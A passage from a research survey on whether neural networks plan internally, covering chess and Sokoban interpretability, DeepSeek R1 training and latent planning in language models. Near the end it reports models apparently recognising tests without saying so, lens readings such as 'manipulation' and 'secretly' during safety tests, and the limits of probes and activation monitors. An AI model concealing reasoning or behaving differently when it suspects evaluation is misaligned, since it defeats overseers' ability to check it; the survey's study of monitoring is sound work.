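Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, directly tested whether such records need to be correct. They trained small language models on A-star searches through mazes and built a checker that replays each written search. It rejects a search if any step is impossible, such as entering a wall, or if the final plan doesn't follow from the search. One model solved 79.9% of new mazes of the type it had trained on, and 97.7% of those solutions came with a valid search. A similar model, tested on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, solved 16.2%, and 51.8% of those solutions came with a valid search.

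They then shuffled the training data so that each maze was paired with the search from a different maze. The model trained on these mismatched records solved 83.3% of the mazes without producing a single valid search, compared with 10.0% for a model trained on solutions alone. Writing something before the answer clearly helped, even when it didn't describe a search of the maze being solved. Perhaps the extra tokens just gave the network more forward passes before it answered.

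Reinforcement learning didn't reliably make the search records more accurate. In one model, it raised the share of mazes solved from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid searches fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In another, about 98% of searches stayed valid on the type of maze it had trained on. The checker fails a search for a single bad step in thousands of tokens, and the main experiments used small models trained only on mazes. Even so, the results show that a model can write what looks like a search log and reach the right answer some other way. Valmeekam and colleagues found the same mismatch in the original Searchformer.

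### Tree search in the training of reasoning models

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search while developing R1, an early open reasoning model, and abandoned it. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the decisions behind R1, one reason was that the value model meant to guide the search was hard to train, so the language model couldn't keep improving through search as AlphaZero does.

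*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the simpler training that the company used instead. The model writes 16 complete answers to a question, and a program gives each a reward r, mainly for being correct. The training signal for an answer is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the 16 answers. If four are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, each correct answer gets a signal of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same signal.

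This training alone raised the first version, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition. During training, the model began to write longer answers in which it checked its work and tried alternative approaches, although no programmer had specified a procedure for this. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7%.

Tree search can help language models, despite DeepSeek's failure with it. *DeepSearch* (2025) built tree search into the reinforcement learning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematics tests, a record for its size at the time. The alternative it was compared with used 5.7 times as much computing time.

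Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, also kept the tree search. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's method to search for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Like the rules of chess for AlphaZero, Lean determines which steps are legal and when the goal has been reached.

### Equal strength from different methods

For many safety decisions, what a program can achieve matters most, and its results show this. A network that plays at master strength is that capable whether or not it searches, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a system is weak at planning just because it wasn't given a planning procedure.

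The results are much weaker evidence of how the program reached its moves. The ChessBench transformer solved 95.4% of the puzzles and AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%, yet AlphaZero was 171 Elo points stronger in the tournament. Miłosz and colleagues found an even larger mismatch between puzzle accuracy and playing strength when they trained a copy of Chessformer on puzzles alone. Its accuracy on their larger puzzle set rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, while its rating fell by about 258 points.

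Tests that vary how far ahead a player must calculate are more informative. Without search, the original Chessformer network solved 99.9% of mates in one, 92.6% of mates in three and 58.0% of mates in five. Longer mates require more correct moves, but that explains only part of the decline. If each move in a mate in five were equally difficult, a 58.0% success rate would mean the network got about 90% of the moves right, well below its accuracy on mates in one. A full-width search deep enough to reach the mate would always find it.

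Leela's network can misjudge even short mates. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a position in which the network gave a mate in one a probability of only 28.8% and preferred another move.

These failures show that the network isn't reproducing a full search, but they fit several other methods. The network might recognize patterns that usually lead to mate, or it might follow a few promising lines for a few moves inside its layers and lose track of longer ones. Either method could produce the same rating and the same decline with depth. Telling them apart requires measuring and changing the network's activations while it chooses a move.

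## Look-ahead found inside game-playing networks

Strong chess networks hold information about moves several turns ahead, and changing that information changes the move they play. Researchers have found the same in networks that play Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. There is much less evidence that any of these networks compares many possible futures, as a tree search does.

Both games are unusually convenient for this research. Their rules are fixed, so a researcher can list every legal move and work out exactly where it leads. In chess, researchers can also check a probe's readings against the best line of play from a strong engine. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, points out that language offers neither advantage.

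The design of Leela's transformer also makes look-ahead easier to find. It has one token per square, so every layer contains a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Monroe and colleagues argue that this lets each token specialize in its own square instead of representing the whole board. The last step of the network scores a move using only the squares where the piece starts and lands. Someone looking for signs of a future rook move to h4 therefore has a good idea which activations to check, whereas a language model's design offers no such guidance.

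### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Some earlier work looked for concepts that describe the current position. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues trained probes to read human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations at different layers and at different points in its training. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it couldn't have copied the concepts from people. According to Litman's summary, the probes read one concept, having both bishops, most clearly from the middle and late layers, and only late in training.

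Schut and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players didn't already have. Lin and colleagues describe the results as machine-specific concepts that people can learn. Schut and colleagues used example positions to teach some of these concepts to four top grandmasters, who then got better at solving positions of the same kind. The sample is tiny, and better solutions don't prove that the players had grasped the same idea the network uses. Still, the study suggests that people can learn some of a superhuman system's concepts without reading its search log.

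Neither result shows planning, because a network could recognize a pair of bishops, or a pattern no human has named, from the pieces on the board without considering future moves.

### Reading Leela's next move but one

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for representations of future moves in a 15-layer, 109-million-parameter Leela policy network, which they ran without search. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line for both sides.

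"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests Leela on positions that a player can't easily solve by recognizing a pattern. It therefore excludes every puzzle in which a tiny chess network gave more than 10% probability to any of the moves the player has to find. It also excludes puzzles that Leela got wrong, since there is no reason to expect a network to represent a line it misses. Of the rest, it keeps only those in which the opponent's reply was easy to predict. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or one in 40.

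In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The study counts each side's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

If Leela looks ahead here, its activations on h4 should matter before the rook gets there. To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a second version of each position with one small change, such as an extra pawn. They chose changes that made Leela's preferred move bad but hardly affected the tiny network. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered version.

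In layer 10, replacing the activations on the square where the third move lands had an average effect equivalent to cutting the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. Leaving out the changed square and the one where the first move lands, the same replacement on even the most sensitive other square had an average effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to only about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a route by which this information reaches the decision. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares. One head in layer 12, L12H12, often passes information from the third move's destination back to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). When they set the single number that controls this transfer to zero, the effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Removing the other 4,095 numbers in the same head did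 much less damage.

Another 78 heads follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with longer lines, the researchers blocked the heads for the piece making the third move from reading that move's destination square. The right move lost at least as much probability in 60% of these puzzles. The network apparently uses such heads to work out what the piece could do after it arrives.

The last test used a probe to predict the third move from Leela's activations and the square where the first move lands. The probe was 92% accurate on puzzles it hadn't trained on. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

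The 92% depends heavily on how Jenner and colleagues chose the positions. Every puzzle has an almost forced line, and Leela assigns at least 50% probability to each of the player's moves when that move is due. So the figure doesn't estimate how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game. The selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection. This is usually because the reply captures the piece that just moved there.

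Most of the effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. For attention head L12H12, the result reversed: the 4,095 other attention weights mattered more than the one linking the third move to the first. The clearest piece of the mechanism may therefore be specialized for sacrifices. The causal tests still show that Leela uses information about a future move in some difficult positions, which a probe alone could not show.

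### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves in the same network. The count includes both sides, so the seventh move is the player's own fourth. The probe was less accurate for more distant moves. Its accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still better than on a network with random weights.

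That limit roughly fits the newer Chessformer network's trouble with mates in five, which take nine moves on this count.

Cruz also sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found that the network handled the groups differently. Head L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's square and the player then moved elsewhere, especially if checkmate was near. Another head, L12H17, was more active when there was no mate. L12H12 seemed to respond to the same pattern of squares whether it occurred in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven, which suggests that the network learned a reusable way to carry information back from later moves. But Cruz admits that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

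A search also has to consider more than one line. Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines, A and B, where Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of B's third move often made Leela more likely to choose A's first move. The network therefore seems to hold information about both lines at once.

It is less clear whether the network compares the two lines. Move probabilities must add up to 100%, so anything that weakens B tends to raise A's probability, even if the two lines never interact inside the network. Two lines are also far fewer than the hundreds of simulations AlphaZero runs for each move.

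Lin and colleagues studied rival moves in BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. They trained simplified replacements for its layers, in which only a few units, called features, are active at a time. Many features have a meaning that a program can check against the board. For example, one marks the player's own pawns, and another marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. Three chess players rated how consistently the features behaved on a scale from 1 to 5. Two types of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's own neurons.

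For each of BT4's top two moves, Lin and colleagues listed the 100 features that most affected the move's probability. The two lists overlapped by only 7% on average, and by less than 2% when the network was confident. Features on the same list affected one another much more strongly than they affected features on the other list. The network seems to evaluate the two moves separately until the output step turns their scores into probabilities. In Monte Carlo tree search, by contrast, the results for one move affect how much the program searches the others.

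Lin and colleagues also traced the mate in one to which BT4 gave a probability of only 28.8%. White's queen mates by taking a pawn on h7, where White's bishop protects the queen. When they copied the rook-defence feature onto h7, as if a black rook guarded the square, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. This makes sense because the move wouldn't be mate if a rook could capture the queen.

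Other parts of the computation made less sense. Removing White's own pawn on g2, which seems to have nothing to do with the mate, raised the probability to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but switching off the feature that marks it had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues think the network gave too much weight to defense. AlphaZero's search would have scored the mate as a win by the rules the first time it tried the move, regardless of how the network evaluated the pawn. The analysis covers a single position chosen for close study, and some of BT4's features still have no clear interpretation.

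Where a network performs a computation can also depend on its settings. Maia-3, a Chessformer network that imitates human players, takes a player's rating as one of its inputs. Litman raised that input from 700 to 2500 without changing any weights, and removed each attention head in turn to see which mattered. For knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, the average depth of the important heads increased by 0.88 layers in an eight-layer network, compared with about half a layer for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks.

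When the network imitates stronger players, the important heads move deeper. This shift was about as large for mates in one as for mates in three, and it occurred even for blunders, so it is weak evidence that the network looks further ahead. But it does mean that a monitor built around particular heads may miss the important ones after someone changes the model's settings.

### Correct solutions that the last layers override

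A network can look ahead successfully and still play the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues found puzzles where a middle layer of Leela favours the solution but the final output doesn't, and they call these puzzles "forgotten". They found them with the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and feeds a layer's activations straight to the output stage to show which move the network would have played had it stopped there.

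The later layers usually improve play greatly. A program that plays the second-to-last layer's top-ranked move has a rating of 1670, compared with 2268 for the complete network. Forgotten puzzles are still common. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so the network could clearly follow the winning line after it had started.

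About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of them the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution. Nearly half end in checkmate. In 97% of cases, the network's own value output rates the position after the right move higher than the position after the move it plays.

To check whether look-ahead fails in these positions, Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three of Jenner and colleagues' tests. The third move's destination again had an unusually large effect. In 61.6% of the puzzles, cutting the one connection in L12H12 had a larger effect than cutting all the others in that head. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The causal effects were somewhat smaller than usual, partly because the network gave the right move less probability to begin with. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the right move still ranked first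 after the last attention step, so most of the failures arose in the last stage of the final layer.

To find out what overrides the solution, Sandmann and colleagues used formulas from an old version of Stockfish that measure features such as king safety and threats. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king or reduced the opponent's threats. The researchers call these learned preferences "safety priors", where "safety" means safe play on the board.

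The researchers then changed the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this steering, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They had tuned the steering on a separate, general set of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles in that set that it had failed without steering, and failed 129 that it had solved.

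The result is good evidence that a preference for safe play causes many of the errors. It doesn't prove that steering only brought out answers the network already had, because steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved without it. Steering may work partly by making the network more aggressive, which helps in puzzles because the solution is often a sacrifice or an attack. In ordinary games, the same change could make play worse.

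Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the training method caused the forgetting, since Leela learns to match the results of search rather than to solve puzzles. They ran the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles. The right move received 93.1% of the visits on average and the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have corrected the network, but the training data probably didn't include them. The preference for safety presumably works well in the games Leela learned from and carries over to positions where it works poorly.

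Given enough time, tree search corrects these errors. The last layer slows the correction but makes the search more efficient on puzzles the network already solves. A network that runs without search has no such correction.

An auditor who checked only the look-ahead mechanism would find it working but could easily predict the wrong move. A mistake in the output is also only weak evidence that the network couldn't find the answer. To predict behaviour from a network's internals, researchers have to trace the solution to the output and look for anything that competes with it.

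### Plans in agents that never saw a planner

Leela's network learned from the results of tree search, so its look-ahead might be a compressed copy of that search. DRC, a type of network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, allows a cleaner test because it learns Sokoban from rewards alone, with no search to imitate and no programmer-supplied model of the game.

The usual version runs its three layers three times before each action, so it is a small example of recurrent depth. It also carries its hidden state from one action to the next. Each layer has 32 numbers for every square of the board, so researchers again know where to look.

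Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such an agent plans. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated their consequences and acted on them. Their probes used the 32 numbers at a square to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes far outperformed similar probes given only the board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

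These maps also showed the plans developing. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, much like a two-way search run in parallel. In some levels, the agent first formed a short, blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 more runs through its layers, the routes better predicted what it later did. However, the resemblance to search and most of the evidence that the agent evaluates its plans come from looking at examples.

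To test whether the agent's plans affect its actions, Bush and colleagues built levels in which it could take a short or a long route. They then edited its activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as used. The agent took the long route and solved the level in 90–99% of attempts, depending on the layer they edited. Random edits of the same size worked about 30% of the time. Edits meant to make the agent push a box along a longer route succeeded less often, between 56% and 81% of the time.

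Those levels were simple and handmade. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used difficult levels from a standard collection. Their probe predicted over 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happened, in a game limited to 120 steps. They left out the first five steps of each level because the plan was still forming.

They also tried to change the direction of individual pushes. The agent followed the direction they chose 49.3% of the time. They noticed that attempts tended to fail when the chosen push would obviously trap a box. When they counted an attempt as successful if any of the three other directions worked, the success rate rose to 82.5%.

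The agent also tends to walk in circles before it touches a box, although every step incurs a small penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan grew by about 2.0 squares per step while it circled, compared with 1.4 at other times. Forcing it to pause for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circling. When they retrained the agent with a low-penalty "do nothing" action, it replaced many of the circles with pauses. Most of the circling evidently gives the network more time to compute, though someone watching only the agent's moves would probably take it for a fault.

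Giving the agent extra time with six pauses also raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%, mainly because it stopped making levels impossible by pushing its first box too early. Performance fell slightly beyond 16 pauses.

### How the Sokoban network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. The network stores 32 numbers per square in each of its three layers, which makes 96 channels, each effectively a map of the board. They found that 59 of these channels store routes. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right when it reaches that square.

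The network builds a route in roughly four steps:

1. Weights that detect boxes and targets start short pieces of route next to them.
2. Other weights extend each piece by a square or so at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They prefer to continue straight and turn more reluctantly.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The weights that extend a route also carry these numbers back along it, erasing the last few squares so that another route can grow.
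4. If two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The network stores later moves in separate channels. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second box's move until the first box has passed.

Several tests support this account. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the stored contents of the 59 route channels, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the route channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of route channels doesn't fully explain the difference. When they removed the weights through which two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. Strengthening the extension weights by a factor of 1.4 let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.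 The main findings held in four other networks that they trained separately.

Editing the channels directly also controlled the agent better than editing through probes. For the agent's own movements, direct edits succeeded 53.2% of the time and probe-based edits 20.7%. For boxes, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%. The probes had given some weight to channels that only correlated with the plan. A probe can therefore predict behaviour well without isolating exactly what causes it.

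Researchers disagree about whether this mechanism counts as search. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They couldn't find a value for each plan in the network, and the pauses the network needed didn't correlate with how much searching A-star had to do on the same levels. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network wasn't searching by that definition.

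The 2025 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues suggests that they may have found no separate value because the numbers that store a route also seem to act as its score. Targets strengthen a route, obstacles weaken it, and the strongest route survives. Longer routes don't get lower scores, even though the agent received a small penalty for every step in training. The agent still usually takes the shorter route because it connects a box to a target first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

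Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, the kind of learned optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues warned about. The label seems partly right, because the network builds alternative routes, rejects some and follows the one that remains, and nobody programmed it to. But Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an objective that the system explicitly represents. This network's preference for short routes exists only in how quickly its weights extend them, so an overseer who searched the activations for a stored goal of "use few steps" wouldn't find one.

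## Planning found inside language models

Language models sometimes select a word before they write the words that lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call this latent planning and set two conditions for it. First, the model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes it to produce that word (forward planning). Second, the same representation must cause the model to write a context that suits the word (backward planning).

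The second condition excludes many cases that look like planning. Suppose a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the model would have written "is" whichever city was the capital, so the representation probably didn't affect the choice of that word.

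A successful probe is even weaker evidence of planning. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, even though counting by twos requires no plan. Hanna and Ameisen argue that several earlier studies of language models called something planning after showing only that a probe could read it. The chess experiments by Jenner and colleagues went further and met something close to the second condition, because changing the activations on a future move's square changed Leela's preferred current move.

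### From "accountant" back to "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, so a model that writes one word at a time has to look ahead to get it right. Hanna and Ameisen gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural ending is "an accountant". They tested five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters.

All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest wrote "a" every time, even before "accountant". The models in between got better at "an" as they got larger, but only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote it in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

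Another test checked whether models choose "is" or "are" to match the number that follows. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model should write "is 1". The models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the number but often produced phrases like "there are 1 dog", because they didn't use the number early enough to choose the right verb.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the mechanism using transcoders, which are simplified replacements for part of each layer, similar to those Lin and colleagues trained for Leela. In the largest Qwen-3 model, features for accounting are active at the word "is", before the model has written "a" or "an". These features activate another group that promotes "an".

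Hanna and Ameisen then set the planning features to zero in cases where a model had correctly chosen "an", and the probability of "an" fell. When they multiplied the features by five in cases where the model had chosen wrongly, the probability of "an" rose sharply. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so those models seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism. Multiplying random features didn't help. Neither change had much effect where the right article was "a", which suggests that the planning features matter mainly when they have to counteract the model's tendency to write the more common word.

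There are two simpler explanations for these results. The accounting features might promote "an" directly because the network represents "accountant" and "an" in similar ways. Hanna and Ameisen checked this by boosting the planning features while freezing all the others. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through intermediate features. Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word, in which case it wouldn't be planning. That is less plausible for "is 1 dog", where they found the same kind of mechanism.

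### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The definition of latent planning grew out of an earlier experiment in which a model planned further ahead. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

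When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit" instead. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began with the moon casting "its gentle light", and the model's original second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The whole line changed to fit the new ending, so this example meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

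Anthropic researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may sometimes improvise.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in the Qwen-3 family, using 985 first lines written by a larger Qwen model. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of the couplets with a full rhyme and at least matched the vowels in about 80%. But it showed little sign of planning when it started the second line. Towards the end of that line, features that detect the end of a line of verse became active and made the model attend back to the end of the first line, which supplied the rhyme sound just before the model needed it.

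The researchers then tried to change the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original sound and boosted those for a different one. In the larger models, up to about 40% of the second lines then rhymed with the new sound, which is evidence of forward planning.

To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word from each altered line and from the original line, and had the model finish both while they kept steering it towards the new sound. If the model had written the altered line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more easily from the altered line than from the original. It did about equally well from both. Steering had changed the earlier words, but not in a way that clearly prepared for the new ending.

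There were some signs of shorter plans. In a few couplets, the largest model had an active feature for a specific upcoming word, such as "night", before it wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while models continued simple children's stories. Larger models were more likely to build a suitable phrase around the word. But few outputs contained the word, made sense and also adapted the context, and the results depended heavily on how strongly the researchers boosted the feature.

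Planning in this family therefore grows with scale, but even the 14-billion-parameter model seldom plans more than a short phrase. Pre-training may be partly responsible. A model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still sees "an" in the human text, so the mistake doesn't make its next prediction harder. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own text could create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its mistakes.

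### Where the rhyme information sits

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They asked where a model stores information about an upcoming rhyme and whether it uses the information stored there.

They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the word that would end the second line. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break were much more accurate than probes at the words that followed it. The rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary prose, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Judging by the probe results alone, all three models seem to plan their rhymes at the line break.

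Ma and Rui then used activation patching, the method Jenner and colleagues used to replace the activations on a chess square. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". While the model completed the "fright" couplet, they replaced the activations at one position with those from the "fear" version. If the second line then ended in "appear", the replaced activations had affected the rhyme.

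| Model | New rhyme after replacing the last word's activations | New rhyme after replacing the line break's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the information at the line break. In the other 13 models, replacing the activations there produced the new rhyme at most 7% of the time. Those models mostly used the last word of the first line, which fits the look-up mechanism that Hanna and Ameisen traced in Qwen-3. An overseer relying on probes would have found a "plan" at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but altering it would have had almost no effect on the rhyme.

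In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. When only those heads carried information from a different rhyme word, the model switched to the new rhyme in 57% of its completions. Replacing all the activations at the line break in the single most effective layer made it switch in 63%. Random sets of heads had no effect.

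These percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of lines, with 20 completions for each. Ma and Rui also measured whether the rhyme changed, which corresponds to forward planning, but they didn't test whether Gemma-3-27B writes the rest of its line to suit the ending. They also don't know why this model differs from the others. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the largest Llama model has more than twice as many parameters.

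### Reading the activations of stronger models

Someone overseeing a deployed model often won't know what plan to look for, whereas a researcher who studies couplets knows to look for a rhyme. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that turn activations into readable words without requiring a specific guess about the plan.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July, introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists words that a model is disposed to say now or later. It improves on the logit lens, which Sandmann and colleagues used on Leela and which assumes that middle layers store information in the same form as the last layer. The Jacobian lens corrects for the difference with a matrix for each layer ℓ:

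J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final layer's list at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h_ℓ,t would change h_final,t′. Averaging over many tokens in 1,000 texts keeps an activation's general effect and removes effects specific to one text. To read a new activation, researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and pass the result through the model's output stage, which gives a ranked list of words.

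When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the request nor the answer. In safety tests, the lens showed "leverage" and "manipulation" even when the output mentioned no such strategy. For a model trained to write malicious code, the words included "secretly" and "trick".

In some tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the situation as a test. The researchers found that removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model hadn't otherwise shown. When they suppressed all the representations that the lens can read, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. At least some of a model's unwritten reasoning therefore seems to depend on representations of things it could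 say.

A word like "secretly" gives an overseer a reason to investigate but does not reveal the steps of a plan. The lens also detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report early results from an improved version, the J++ lens. It sorts activations into groups, calculates a matrix for each and gives little weight to the groups that produce poor readings. In their tests, it found the intermediate results that a model used in its reasoning more reliably than the original lens did.

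The other method produces whole sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, on the theory that the second copy can rebuild the activation only if the description contains the same information. The trained pairs recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

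Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with the carrot couplet. At the line break, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then converted both descriptions into activations and added the difference between the two to the model's own activations. In one completion the model wrote, "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The plan at the line break evidently influences Opus 4.6's rhyme, though the edit didn't replace that plan with an equally coherent one.

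The same method helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the descriptions had mentioned a Russian-speaking user well before the reply began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. They could confirm this by reading the data.

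Other descriptions are harder to confirm. Some indicated that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but did not say so. These were more common in tests than in real conversations, and less common once the researchers had made a test more realistic. Accurate descriptions would probably follow this pattern, but there is no direct record of what the model suspected.

The descriptions can also contain invented details. For a text about a royal dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when such details are wrong, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

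However, a description can be false even when the reconstruction from it is accurate. Training begins from summaries written by Claude. When researchers replaced these with implausible statements for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, reconstruction was nearly as accurate, but 99.3% of the resulting statements were implausible. Apparently, the two copies can pass information through false sentences as long as the second copy has learned to decode them. An overseer should therefore treat a description as a lead to follow up, as the researchers did with the Russian replies.

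In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) explains how Anthropic's team now plans to use methods like these. The team's main aim used to be a full account of a network's mechanisms. Lindsey writes that it now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including checking activations for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put in writing and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason Lindsey gives is that more of the models' thinking now happens without written reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind in December 2025.

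This is a sensible response to urgent problems, but it makes researchers less likely to soon produce a complete, step-by-step account of how a frontier model plans. Overseers will probably have to work with partial accounts for some time.

### How the evidence compares with chess and Sokoban

Researchers have successfully used probes, activation patching, learned features and steering on both game networks and language models, but the findings have carried over less well than the methods.

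The plans found in language models are shorter than those found in game-playing networks. A probe on the Sokoban agent predicted most box pushes 50 steps ahead, and probes on Leela found some information about the player's own fourth move. The language model looks one word ahead in the article experiment and about eight tokens ahead in the couplets. Those eight tokens may also depend on just one decision, the choice of rhyme. In a chess line of the same length, each move depends on the opponent's last reply. None of the language experiments traced a series of decisions that depend on one another in this way.

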